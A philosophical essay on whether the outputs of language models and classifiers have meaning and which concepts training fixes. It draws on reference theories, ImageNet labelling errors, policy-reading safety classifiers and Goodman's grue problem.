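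Koch replies that reference does not require such a connection, since Martha can refer to Obama without being able to pick him out. Kripke also requires a new speaker to intend to use the name as others do, which poses a difficulty because Koch assumes that language models have no intentions. He argues that this requirement is meant to ensure continuity between earlier and later uses. People ensure it by forming an intention when they learn the name. After that, he thinks, they only need to avoid forming a conflicting one, since most people use names without thinking about whom they defer to. In a language model, the design ensures continuity, because engineers build the model to use words as the training texts use them. Koch extends the argument to words for kinds, including "water", "tiger" and "money".

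Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, agrees that the words refer but rejects this argument. He doubts that models use words in "just the same way" as people. Models build lists of numbers from statistics about which words occur together, and a model trained on someone's description of a red beach ball cannot see a beach ball. He also thinks Koch overlooks implicit intentions. If a speaker said she had not intended to refer to anyone by "Obama", we would begin to doubt that she had referred to anyone.

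Green's own argument relies on J. L. Austin's idea of a phatic act, which is producing words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. An English speaker who knows which word is the noun and which is the verb can say the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without understanding it, and the words still mean that the dog barks. Dust that happened to settle in the same shapes would not form words. Language models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that the words they produce have their ordinary meanings. The argument covers words such as "every" and "not", which nobody introduced by pointing at a sample.

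Koch could probably use a weaker premise. He needs continuity in what words refer to, and two speakers can have that even if they learned a word differently and only one of them can see. Green's argument is simpler, but it shows less about concepts. He accepts that a speaker can perform a phatic act without understanding the words, so a model's word "dog" could refer to dogs even if the model had no concept of a dog. The argument also doesn't apply to an image classifier that outputs only "category 7", because that output involves no grammar.

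Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, think that a speaker's intentions are indispensable to meaning. In their example, Sita believes that a flying mammal is stuck in a window and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that the object is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to mean that. Yet what she said seems false, which suggests that her intention determines what "bat" means here. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue more generally that any string of letters could have had countless meanings, and that only a speaker's attitudes, which may be implicit, tie a particular use of it to one set of conventions. They remind externalists that Kripke himself required an intention to defer.

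They also argue that language models lack even implicit intentions of this kind, since training teaches them only to predict the next piece of text. One of their reasons is that "bat" enters the network as the same list of numbers whichever meaning it has. That is true of the input, but later layers combine those numbers with information from the surrounding words, so the activity for "bat" differs between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. This difference might still fall short of an intention. They disagree with Koch mainly about whether reference needs intentions themselves or only the continuity that intentions usually provide.

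The argument has less force against an ordinary classifier. If people train a "bat" detector on photographs of the animal, their intentions and the photographs both determine which meaning the label has. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept this and say that the label means something to the people who use it but nothing to the network.

### A fox at dusk

If a classifier's label means "dog", it should be possible for the classifier to be wrong about dogs. Suppose a small network receives three yes/no features of an animal, written as 1 or 0. It multiplies "dog-like outline" by 10, "visible red coat" by −10 and "visible white tail tip" by 0, then adds the results and subtracts 5. It outputs "dog" when the total is above zero. The engineers trained it only on animals photographed by day, and none of the dogs had a red coat or a white tail tip.

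| Animal | Dog-like outline | Visible red coat | Visible white tail tip | In training? | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | 5 | dog |
| Cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | −5 | not a dog |
| Fox by day | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | −5 | not a dog |
| Fox at dusk | 1 | 0 | 1 | no | 5 | dog |

At dusk a fox's coat looks grey, and the network labels the fox "dog". That label is wrong if the network's category is dogs, but correct if its category is dogs-or-foxes-at-dusk.

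The information an answer carries is not enough to determine what it represents. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that carrying information provides no way to identify misrepresentation and usually no single content. Someone who first puts on glasses that flip the image reaches left for things on the right, though their visual system carries as much information about where things are as it did before. In the table, the answer "dog" matches the category dogs-or-foxes-at-dusk perfectly and the category of dogs less well. If the best match determined the content, the network could never be wrong. Cappelen and Dever make a similar point about a stop sign detector that small changes to an image can fool. The changes cause misclassification only if the network was detecting stop signs, rather than some complicated property of the pixels that usually goes with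 them.

In 1981 Fred Dretske proposed that the period in which someone learns a word fixes its content. A teacher corrects a child's mistakes until the child uses the word only for the right things. The word's content is the information it carried at the end of that period, so later uses can be false. During training, our network came to answer "dog" only for dogs. It gave its answer about the fox after training, so on this view the answer is an error.

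Jerry Fodor objected that no principled line separates learning a word from using it. He also objected that Dretske ignored what would have happened if training had gone differently. If a fox at dusk had turned up during training, the learner would have called it a dog. So training had linked the word "dog" to dogs-or-foxes-at-dusk, even though the learner happened not to come across such a fox.

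Supervised training helps answer both objections. The learning period usually has a clear end, when engineers stop changing the weights, although they may start again later. And if the training data had included a fox at dusk with the correct label, its cross-entropy loss would have been about 5.0, against 0.007 for each of the other animals, and training would have changed the weights to reduce that loss.

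But this answer relies on the labeller's concept of a dog, so it cannot explain how the labeller came to have one. It also assumes that the labeller would have recognised the fox. If the photograph was dark enough to fool people too, the labeller would have written "dog" and there would have been no correction. Asking what the labeller would say after a closer look leads to the same problem that Carnap's linguist had with Karl and the cow.

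Dretske's proposal is also hard to apply to real classifiers. For him, a signal carries the information that something is a dog only if the signal makes this certain. Many trained networks make some mistakes even on their training examples, so their labels never carry that information. If a high probability is enough, the wider category is again the better candidate, because an animal is always at least as likely to be a dog or a fox as to be a dog.

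### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Dogs cause the answer "dog", and so do foxes at dusk. As an alternative, Fodor proposed that the answer is about dogs if the causal link from foxes depends on the link from dogs but not the other way round. Foxes cause the answer only because they look like dogs, so they would stop causing it if dogs did, whereas dogs would still cause it if foxes stopped.

We can test this on the small network by breaking one link at a time. Changing the weight for the tail tip from 0 to −5.1 brings the fox's total to −0.1 and leaves the dog's at 5, so only the fox link breaks. If we instead change the constant to −10.1 and the weight for the tail tip to 0.2, the dog's total is −0.1 and the fox's is 0.1, so only the dog link breaks. The two changes are about the same size, so nothing in the weights makes one link depend on the other. Without the tail tip, the dog and the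 fox at dusk would give the network the same input, and no change to the weights could break only one link.

The result is different if we change the training labels instead. If the labellers had marked all the dogs "not a dog", every training label would have been the same, and the network would probably have learned to give that answer to everything, including foxes at dusk. If they had added foxes at dusk and marked them "not a dog", the network could have learned this and still recognised dogs. So the network answers "dog" to foxes at dusk because dogs were labelled "dog" in training, while its answer to dogs doesn't depend on its answer to foxes. Supervised training therefore supports a historical version of Fodor's condition, but he meant the condition to be about a thinker's present dispositions, not how the thinker came to have them.

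### Millikan's functions and the frog

A frog will snap at almost any small dark moving thing, including a lead pellet. When a pellet goes by, the frog's visual signal could be a false report of a fly or a true report of a small dark moving thing. Ruth Millikan decides between these readings by looking at the parts of the frog that use the signal. The tongue and stomach did their job in the frog's ancestors when the signal led to food, which is why frogs still have the mechanism. On her view, the signal therefore means something like "frog food here", and it is false when a pellet triggers it.

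Fodor replied that natural selection can't settle which of the descriptions is right. Where frogs evolved, the small dark moving things were nearly all flies, so snapping at either got a frog the same food. Karen Neander, who also explains content by function, thinks the signal is about small dark moving things, because the visual system is built to respond to them. On her account, the frog sees the pellet correctly but gets no food from it.

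In a classifier, training plays the part of selection. Training kept the weights because they produced a low loss, and this is true whether we describe the network as detecting dogs or as detecting dog-like outlines without red coats. So Fodor's point also applies to the training examples. But supervised training, unlike evolution, involves people who had a category in mind, and who would have labelled the photographs differently if that category had been "dog-like outline without a red coat". An account like Neander's could still take the network's content to be dog-like outlines without red coats, because those are what the network responds to.

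Millikan's emphasis on use also raises the question of whose use counts. Suppose the engineers built the network for a website that reunites owners with lost dogs, and a farmer buys a copy to sound an alarm near a henhouse. When the network reacts to a fox, it does what the farmer wants. But the farmer's purpose had no influence on the weights, so on a theory like Millikan's the network's answer is still about dogs, and it is false. The same answer could become true if someone retrained the network for henhouses.

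Function may also limit what language systems can represent. A medical chatbot that asks about symptoms and recommends treatment does its job only if it gets the patient's condition right, and representing rashes and headaches helps it do so. It need not matter that the chatbot has never had a headache, just as Putnam's ignorance of trees did not matter. But a model trained only to predict the next word can do its job by representing words and how often they occur together. On this view, training on human text is not enough to give such a model a concept of headaches, even if Koch is right that its word "headache" refers to them.

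### When intention, labels and loss disagree

In the cases so far, the labels have matched the labellers' aims, but the two can differ. Cappelen and Dever describe a programmer, Pat, who labels past borrowers "high risk" if they failed to repay, but mistakenly gives the same label to three people, A, B and C, who did repay. SmartCredit's concept could be high risk, which is what Pat meant, or "high risk or one of A, B and C", which is what the labels record. Pat also invents and labels some borrowers to get more data. There is no fact about whether an invented person would have repaid, so those labels record only what Pat thinks.

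Kripke's "almost all" suggests how to treat the three mistakes. If nearly all the examples belong to one kind, the word applies to that kind and the rest were errors. This works well for dogs, which share an ancestry and a biology, but less well for people who fail to repay loans, who may have nothing else in common.

The loss function can also affect the concept, because cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than squared error does. Cappelen and Dever imagine that SmartCredit is often confidently wrong about bitcoin speculators. Its concept might then be "high risk" or "high risk or a bitcoin speculator", depending on which loss we use to work it out. Both losses are lowest on average when every score equals the true probability, so the choice between them affects the learned scores only when a network doesn't reach those probabilities.

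Cappelen and Dever choose between such options by adapting a principle of Timothy Williamson's. They prefer the interpretation that gives the network's users the most knowledge. Which interpretation that is can depend on whether the bank lends to bitcoin speculators, so the bank could change SmartCredit's concept by changing its lending policy, even if the network's training and weights stayed the same. An externalist can accept that, but the concept would then do little to explain why the network gave a particular score.

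Intentions and labels alone can't settle which concept the network has. If a programming error reversed every update, so that training pushed the network away from the labels, the output meant for dogs would activate for everything except dogs. The intentions and labels would be unchanged, but it would be odd to say that the network had learned to recognise dogs and always got them wrong. Cappelen and Dever also think that reversing the updates should reverse the content.

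A more general problem is that if the labeller's intention always determined the learned concept, training could never produce a concept other than the target. A network that separated wolves from huskies by the snow would have the concept of a wolf and merely be bad at applying it. That description may be reasonable for counting the network's errors, but predicting its next answer requires knowing about the snow. A historical account therefore needs a minimum level of success below which a network does not have the concept, and the network's history does not determine that level.

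### What history leaves open about sense

If people trained a network's outputs for "triangular" and "trilateral" on triangles, an externalist can say that both are about triangles even when they differ on a picture. But the history that fixes what a concept refers to doesn't explain how the network picks it out. Two classifiers trained to recognise dogs might both be about dogs even if one relies on ears and snouts and the other on collars and leads. Likewise, the causal chains behind the names "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" lead back to the same man, but that doesn't explain how someone can fail to realise this.

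An externalist could try to use history to fix sense too, by identifying a word's sense with the way it got its reference. Suppose one group of people labels pictures "triangular" by counting angles, and another labels the same pictures "trilateral" by counting sides. The two words got their references in different ways, so a network's outputs for them would have different senses. Yet the labels are the same for every picture, and training could give both outputs the same weights. The difference in sense would then lie entirely in how people produced the labels, and nothing in the network would correspond to it.

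## How trainers specify the concept they want

A network cannot determine from labels alone whether people sorted triangles by their angles or by their sides. Trainers can also describe the category in writing, compare pairs of answers, or give a model a definition to read each time it classifies. These methods differ in how much of the trainers' intended concept they convey to the network.

### Labelled examples

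Trainers who mark photographs "dog" or "not a dog" can recognise a dog they have never seen before, and they want the classifier to do the same. They do not usually start from a list of dogs, so their target is closer to an intension than to a class of actual cases, though they may never have put that intension into words. The network receives a finite list of labelled inputs, which is only a sample from the class they want.

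Even when the trainers have a written rule, the network receives only labelled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how safety classifiers are usually built. Staff collect thousands of examples of safe and unsafe text and label them according to a written policy. Training doesn't use the policy itself, only the similarities among the unsafe texts and their differences from the safe ones, and the classifier has to be retrained when the policy changes.

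Sometimes other people cannot consult the rule either. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) covers earlier political science studies, most of which were published without their codebook, the annotators' instructions for applying each category. A language model drafted new codebooks from the published articles, and the researchers checked them by hand. In such cases the original labels survive, but the target concept is partly reconstructed.

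### ImageNet and the two kinds of sunglasses

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, announced in 2009, that Luccioni and Crawford (2024) describe as one of the best-known datasets in machine learning. Its creators began with written definitions. They took the categories from WordNet, a database of English that groups words with the same meaning and gives each group a short definition, or gloss.

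*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) describes how the photographs got their labels. The creators gathered images from the photo site Flickr and general web searches, and gave each a provisional label based on the accompanying text. Workers on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, then saw an image with the gloss and a link to Wikipedia, and voted on whether the object was there. They had no other labels to choose from. The version that most researchers use dates from 2012 and has 1,000 categories, over a million training images and 50,000 validation images for checking trained models.

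A gloss states a condition, so the creators had something like a rule for each category. But a web search for a word can return pictures that do not fit the gloss. WordNet's gloss for "sunglass" describes a convex lens that focuses the sun's rays and can start a fire. A separate entry, "sunglasses, dark glasses, shades", covers the eyewear. The two glosses differ in extension as well as in sense, yet Kisel and colleagues found that both ImageNet categories represent sunglasses. Most search results for "sunglass" were probably pictures of eyewear, and a worker who saw dark glasses with the word "sunglass" could easily vote yes without reading the gloss closely.

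*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), a relabelling study that allowed several labels per image, gave both labels to example pictures from the categories "sunglass" and "sunglasses". It lists the pair, along with "laptop" and "notebook", among the categories whose images are "semantically and visually indistinguishable". That is a fair description of the pictures, but the two categories' glosses are easy to tell apart.

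Suppose the pictures in both categories came from the same source in equal numbers. An ImageNet classifier usually gives each picture a probability for every category, and its cross-entropy loss depends on the probability it gives the recorded label. The network gets the lowest average loss on new pictures, about 0.69, by giving each of the two labels a probability of 0.5. It could memorise the labels of the training pictures, but that would not help with new ones. No amount of training on such pictures would make the "sunglass" output respond to burning lenses. Someone who thinks labellers' intentions determine content would also have to decide whose intentions count, since the gloss described a lens and the workers approved pictures of eyewear.

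"Tiger cat" went wrong in a similar way. WordNet's gloss is "a cat having a striped coat", but the training pictures include many tigers, as well as wild cats from Central and South America that people also call tiger cats. Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, on this category. It labelled 23.8 per cent of the pictures as tigers and only 6.9 per cent as tiger cats. It labelled most of the others as "tabby", a separate category whose gloss overlaps with that of "tiger cat".

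### What relabelling found

Several research groups have checked ImageNet's validation labels. Kisel and colleagues compared the groups' corrections and found that about 57 per cent of the images had been reviewed by more than one study. Only 33 per cent of all the validation images had the same label in every study that reviewed them. Of those, nearly 94 per cent had a correct original label. Kisel and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to different readings of the category definitions. So the people who run a relabelling study may first have to decide what a category includes, rather than simply recovering the original target concept.

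*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), which used large studies with human annotators, gives examples of pictures that could reasonably have a label other than the recorded one. Kisel and colleagues estimate that 15 to 21 per cent of ImageNet's validation images contain objects from more than one category.

For four related animals, they asked an expert to relabel the validation images:

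| Category | Correct labels | What many of the other images show |
|---|---|---|
| Mink | 68% | Animals too unclear to identify (30%) |
| Weasel | 44% | Polecats (16%), domestic ferrets (10%) and others |
| Polecat | 32% | Domestic ferrets (40%) |
| Black-footed ferret | 2% | Domestic ferrets (80%) |

Each category has 50 validation images, so 2 per cent is one image. A classifier that applied the label "black-footed ferret" to every domestic ferret and to nothing else would match 40 of the 50 labels in that category, while a classifier with the target concept would match only one. The classifier with the wrong concept would therefore get the higher validation score.

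The same procedure can produce different classes on different occasions. The training pictures for "canoe" show mainly canoes, but the validation pictures, collected up to three years later, show only kayaks. When Kisel and colleagues renamed the category "kayak", OpenCLIP's accuracy on the category rose from 48 to 100 per cent.

For some pictures, the recorded labels do not define a function. *When does dough become a bagel?*, by Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, found 797 validation images that also appear in the training set. According to Kisel and colleagues, the copies have different labels. A classifier that gives one label to each array of pixels cannot match both.

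### A written definition of harassment

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes how the technology company Cisco rewrote its definition of harassment. Cisco had a two-paragraph public description, a workbook for human reviewers and a set of instructions for a language model. These contradicted each other on questions such as whether criticism of a public figure's professional performance counts as harassment. Staff debated each contradiction and recorded a ruling, so they settled part of the concept only while writing the new definition.

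The new document has more than 300 lines. It lists what must be present for something to count as harassment and gives steps for deciding, worked examples, and notes on borderline cases. It also has separate labels for intent and content. A user who asks a chatbot for a defamatory message about a coworker shows harassing intent even if the chatbot refuses. A user who asks for a summary of a public forum thread may have no such intent, but the summary can still contain harassing content.

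Berlin and Swanda had people use the full document to label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing AI systems. Three annotators disagreed about intent in 4.3 per cent of the conversations for harassment, 2.3 per cent for hate speech and 30.1 per cent for non-violent crime. When three language models from different companies were given the same document, the figures were 3.8, 1.4 and 8.4 per cent. The models' agreement doesn't prove they were accurate, since they could all make the same mistake.

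In 91 cases, most annotators gave one answer about intent and most models gave the other. Berlin and Swanda found that annotators often chose a neighbouring category, as though only one could apply. The annotators also flagged text that looked harmful on the surface, such as a death threat with no identifiable target or political criticism of a public figure, without working through the document's test. A classifier trained on these labels would learn the annotators' habits rather than the document's rule.

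Giving the definition to a model does not always avoid this problem. Berlin and Swanda also compared the small GPT-5.4 Nano with Anthropic's larger Opus 4.6 on real conversations with ChatGPT. Nano flagged the conversation in 93 per cent of the cases where the two disagreed. It responded to harmful keywords without applying the exceptions that followed them. For example, it treated fictional characters as real targets and discussions of stereotypes as hate speech.

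Larger models made much more use of the detail. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing intent in about 24 of every 1,000 conversations when they had a one-paragraph definition, and in about one when they had the long document. In most of the remaining disagreements that Berlin and Swanda checked, the models cited different but real provisions of the document. The document also had a setting for how cautiously to apply its rules, but the models interpreted "high" and "moderate" differently too.

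### Preference comparisons

Trainers sometimes ask people which of two answers is better instead of asking whether each one is acceptable. They can then train a network to give every answer a score r. If people preferred answer a to answer b, the usual loss is

−log(1/(1 + e^−(r_a − r_b))).

If the network scores the preferred answer 3 and the other answer 2, it gives the preferred answer a probability of about 0.73 of winning, and the loss is about 0.31. Scores of 103 and 102 produce the same loss, because only the difference matters. Comparisons can therefore teach a network to rank answers, but somebody still has to choose a threshold to get a class of acceptable answers.

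The people who compare answers may follow a written rule or rely on their own judgment. Two people may prefer the same answer, one because it is true and the other because it is polite, and the network receives the same result from both. A model can also make the comparisons, guided by a document. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses a written statement of values in training its Claude models, both to make synthetic data and to rank answers. When the document is used for ranking, it affects the network through the order of the answers.

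### Policies turned into synthetic examples

Some trainers start with a written policy and have a language model produce the examples. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that begins with a list of allowed and disallowed kinds of content. Recipes for mustard are allowed, for example, but recipes for mustard gas are not. Claude helps to write many prompts and answers of each kind, including versions in other languages and styles. The trainers have a written rule, but the classifiers learn from these labelled examples and from some harmless queries that a contractor supplied.

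Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a later, two-stage version in which a probe on Claude's internal activity checks every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier. The policy describes content, such as help with chemistry homework, but the probe takes patterns of activity inside a network as input. The target concept therefore applies to a different kind of thing from the classifier's input, as when a classifier for dogs receives pixels.

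Synthetic examples can convey more of an intension than photographs collected from the web, because trainers can ask for cases that rarely occur. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier with published weights, whose developers fixed the policy before generating any data. The policy covers harmful behaviour and legitimate contexts such as journalism, legal discussion and support for victims. It guides a language model in writing harmless examples that share a topic and vocabulary with harmful ones but differ in intent. Carnap's linguist used the horned horse in a similar way, but here the model's interpretation of the policy affects which concept the examples convey.

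A set of made-up cases can also leave out common kinds of real ones. Anthropic used a list of warning signs from the US National Nuclear Security Administration to build a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. On hundreds of synthetic prompts, it caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones, with an overall accuracy of 96.2 per cent. Going by those figures, nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful, whereas most real conversations about nuclear topics are presumably harmless. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news.

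### Policies that a model reads each time

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, released in October 2025, take a policy and a text as input and classify the text as breaking the policy or not. The user can change the policy without changing the weights. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a policy with instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and does not break it, and a few examples close to the boundary. It suggests a length of about 400 to 600 tokens (words or pieces of words) and advises against words such as "generally" and "usually".

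The guide's sample policy defines spam as "unsolicited, repetitive, deceptive, or low-value promotional content". It then lists "This tool changes lives" as an example of allowed content, which seems to conflict with the definition because the sentence could well count as low-value promotion. A person who reads the whole policy will probably follow the example over the definition. The policy's writers therefore express the rule they want through the whole policy rather than the definition alone, and a model has to work out how the parts fit together.

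This approach still uses labels. OpenAI first developed it in an internal model, which it trained on policy-labelling tasks by rewarding answers that matched experts' judgments. The model learned from the experts' labels how to apply a policy, so a new policy can specify a category for which nobody has labelled examples.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test with several policies at once, in which an answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference labels for all of them. The larger safeguard model was correct 46.3 per cent of the time, compared with 32.5 per cent for the general model OpenAI built it from. The measure is strict, since a model that was right 86 per cent of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would get all five right only 47 per cent of the time. OpenAI also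 found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than a model that works directly from the policy.

### When the policy changes

A model might label cases accurately under one policy without following it, because it would have given the same labels anyway. A better test of whether it follows the policy is to change the policy and keep the case the same. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) uses pairs in which one image should get opposite labels under two policies, and counts a pair as correct only if both answers are right. A model that ignored the policy would get half of these answers right but none of the pairs.

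Classifiers with built-in categories often do badly when people give them a new policy. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) tested whether four versions of the safety classifier Llama Guard could tell if a series of actions complied with a supplied policy. They were right between 42 and 58 per cent of the time, while a smaller model trained for the task was right 90 per cent of the time.

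Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took texts that broke a policy and deleted from the policy only the rule each text broke, so that "safe" became the correct answer. The general model Qwen3-4B answered "safe" in 64 per cent of these cases, and in 82 per cent when it reasoned in writing first. DynaGuard-8B, which its developers had trained specifically to apply supplied policies, answered "safe" in only 36 per cent. Changing the order of the rules, which should not affect the labels, lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from about 82 to 74 per cent.

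Two outputs of one network can also give conflicting evidence about whether it has followed a change to its rules. The model in *Jev-Guard* (2026) has one output that chooses between "compliant" and "violation" and another that chooses between "safe" and "unsafe". Its developers edited the rules without changing the weights. The first output was correct both before and after the edit in 21 of the 30 cases where the label should have changed, and in all 30 where it should have stayed the same. The second was correct in all 30 cases where the label should have changed but in only 24 of the others, because it kept labelling a permitted action unsafe.

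A more drastic test attaches definitions to the wrong names. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) had warned that a model with a full codebook might rely on the idea of a category it acquired in earlier training. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, moved each definition in a codebook to a different label, so that the definition of a rally might come under "march". They then counted how often the language model Mistral-7B followed the new pairing and how often it kept the original one:

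| Texts | New pairing | Original pairing | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protests in the United States | 11% | 56% | 33% |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 13% | 21% | 66% |
| Party platforms | 3% | 30% | 67% |

Further training on human labels strengthened the original pairing by 5 to 29 percentage points for both models and all three sets of texts. It reliably increased use of the new pairing in only one of the six combinations of model and texts, by 2 points. Mishra and colleagues also showed the model labelled examples. When these matched the new definitions, the model followed the new pairing much more often.

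Definitions can still help a lot when they fit the labels. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on sorting reports of political events into 15 categories. Their average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.457 with label names alone to 0.633 with a codebook of definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases. Yet reversing the order of the codebook's entries changed 21.2 per cent of the answers on a subset of the reports. Accuracy stayed at about 62 per cent because the changes fixed about as many errors as they introduced.

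When He and colleagues swapped the label names, scores fell to between 0.06 and 0.19. But some of the instructions still used the original names, so the models had conflicting guidance. The swapping tests also mostly used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the leading models of 2026. A swap is also an odd request, and a person told to write "march" for every rally might slip too, even if they understood both definitions. Li and colleagues' deletion test is closer to an ordinary change of policy, because every word keeps its usual meaning.

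### A rule or more input?

A policy-reading model computes a function f(p, x), where p is the policy and x is the text to classify. Fixing p gives an ordinary classifier that maps each x to a label. One set of weights therefore provides a different classifier for each policy, without retraining.

The policy p can be a rule that the classifier follows even though it is also input. The network multiplies and adds the numbers that encode the policy just as it does those that encode the text, and the order of the rules can affect the result as well as their content. But a human reader also receives a written rule as input, in the form of marks on a page, and can still follow it. It is more useful to ask whether the labels depend on the policy in the right way. Reordering or rewording the policy without changing what it requires should leave f's labels the same, while an edit that changes what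 it requires should change the labels in exactly the cases it affects.

By this standard, the models in these tests were given a rule but followed it only in part. Qwen3-4B usually responded when a rule was deleted, provided it reasoned first, while DynaGuard usually did not. Even a model that passed every such test would need more than the policy to label cases. The spam policy gives no criteria for a "low-value" promotion, so the model must rely on what it learned from other texts, just as human reviewers rely on their knowledge of English.

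When a model reads a policy, a difference in sense can also affect what it computes. One policy could define triangles by their angles and another by their sides. The correct labels would be the same, but the model could check a figure's angles under one policy and its sides under the other.

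## Whether the labels pick out one concept

In the three-feature example, the training set contains the four inputs on which features 1 and 2 agree. Of the 256 possible functions, 16 fit the training labels, one for each way of labelling the other four inputs. On each of those other inputs, eight of the 16 functions output "yes" and eight output "no", so counting them gives no reason to expect one label over the other. Learning theory's sample bound gives no such reason either, because it covers only the kinds of input that turn up in training.

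With more features, the number of functions that fit the labels soon becomes enormous. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, trained networks on functions of seven yes/no features, which have 128 possible inputs. Labels for 64 of these inputs leave 2^64 (about 2 × 10^19) functions that fit. A learner that picked one of these functions at random did no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. Trained networks did much better when the target function was simple, so something besides the labels must have favoured some of the fitting functions over others.

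### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same problem about scientific evidence in 1955. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) gives his definition of "grue" as "green before time t or blue after time t". Every emerald examined so far is green, so if t is still in the future, every one of them is also grue. The evidence then fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two imply different colors for emeralds after t.

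Goodman called "green" projectible, meaning that we are willing to extend it from observed cases to new ones. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) distinguishes his question from David Hume's. Goodman accepted Hume's view that past regularities alone do not justify predictions, and asked why we treat only one of two equally supported generalisations as a reasonable conjecture.

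Goodman's view, as *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains, is that what counts as simple depends on the language. In English, "grue" seems more complicated than "green" because its definition mentions a time. But let "bleen" mean blue before t and green after it. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue before t and bleen after it, so for them the definition of "green" would mention a time.

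Classifier A answers "yes" when feature 1 is present, and classifier B answers "yes" when feature 2 is present. Either one can be described in a way that makes it sound like "grue". B matches feature 1 when the two features agree and gives the opposite of feature 1 when they differ, and A is related to feature 2 in the same way. The training labels do not show which classifier is the odd one.

Goodman concluded that the only reason to prefer "green" is that it is entrenched in how people classify things and justify predictions, which may be a historical accident. A newly built network has no such history, but its layout, starting weights, training procedure and input encoding make some functions easier to learn than others.

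### Which fitting functions training favours

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, studied what networks do on a part of the input domain that never occurs in training. They write each feature as 1 or −1, so any function of the features is a sum of products of features, each multiplied by a coefficient. The degree of a product is the number of features in it. They prove that, of the functions that fit the training data, several simple kinds of network learn the one with the least weight on high-degree products. To compare two functions, they sum the squared coefficients of the highest-degree products, and move to the next degree down only if there is a tie. In their experiments, one type of transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, tended to learn the same function.

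One of their examples is a majority vote among three voters, where 1 is a vote in favour and −1 a vote against. The result is

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2.

Suppose that voters 1 and 2 never both vote against in the training data. The function

(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2

then fits every training example, and its degree is 2 instead of 3. If voters 1 and 2 both vote against and voter 3 votes in favour, the majority function gives −1, but the lower-degree function gives 1. A network that learned it would let one voter overrule two, although it had never made a mistake in training.

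In the three-feature example, the functions x₁, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 all fit the training labels and have degree 1. The same principle favours the average, because its squared coefficients add up to 1/2, while the sum is 1 for x₁ and for x₂. Where the features differ, the average is 0, halfway between "yes" and "no". The classifier requires both features if the threshold is just above 0 and at least one of them if it is just below 0, so in both cases it differs from A and B.

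Changing the encoding changes the prediction. Suppose engineers replace feature 2 with a feature that records whether features 1 and 2 agree. The inputs carry the same information as before, but A's function is still a single feature, while B's is now a product of two, so the principle favours A. If the engineers replace feature 1 instead, the principle favours B. The encoding has the role here that Goodman gave to language.

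The principle has exceptions. Abbe and colleagues mention that very large training steps and some other kinds of network put more weight on high-degree products. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024) found in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* that networks may not learn the lowest-degree function when the inputs are integers instead of yes/no features.

Mingard and colleagues describe the preference as one for simple functions. They measured a function's complexity by how far a standard method could compress the list of its 128 labels. Networks with random weights computed simple functions far more often than complex ones. Drawing the starting weights from a wider range weakened this preference. Networks trained from those weights still fitted all 64 training labels, but when the target was simple they made many more mistakes on the remaining inputs. For very complex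 targets, networks did poorly with either range. Averaged over all possible targets, no learner beats any other, so a preference for simple functions helps only if the targets people choose tend to be simple too.

That preference can also lead a network away from the target. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on pictures in which colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on pictures that mixed the cues. A small blue triangle might have the size of class 1, the shape of class 2 and the colour of class 3, so the network's label showed which cue it relied on. Two of the three kinds of network labelled nearly every picture by its colour, so their labels matched each of the other cues only about a third of the time, which is chance level with three classes. The third kind also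 preferred colour, but less strongly.

On photographs of faces, the networks relied on ethnicity more than on gender or age. None of these cues fully explained the labels, so the networks probably also used an unlabelled cue. Scimeca and colleagues explain the preferences by complexity, since the networks favoured cues with shorter descriptions. If the trainers wanted a shape classifier, complexity explains why they got a colour classifier, but it does not make colour the target concept.

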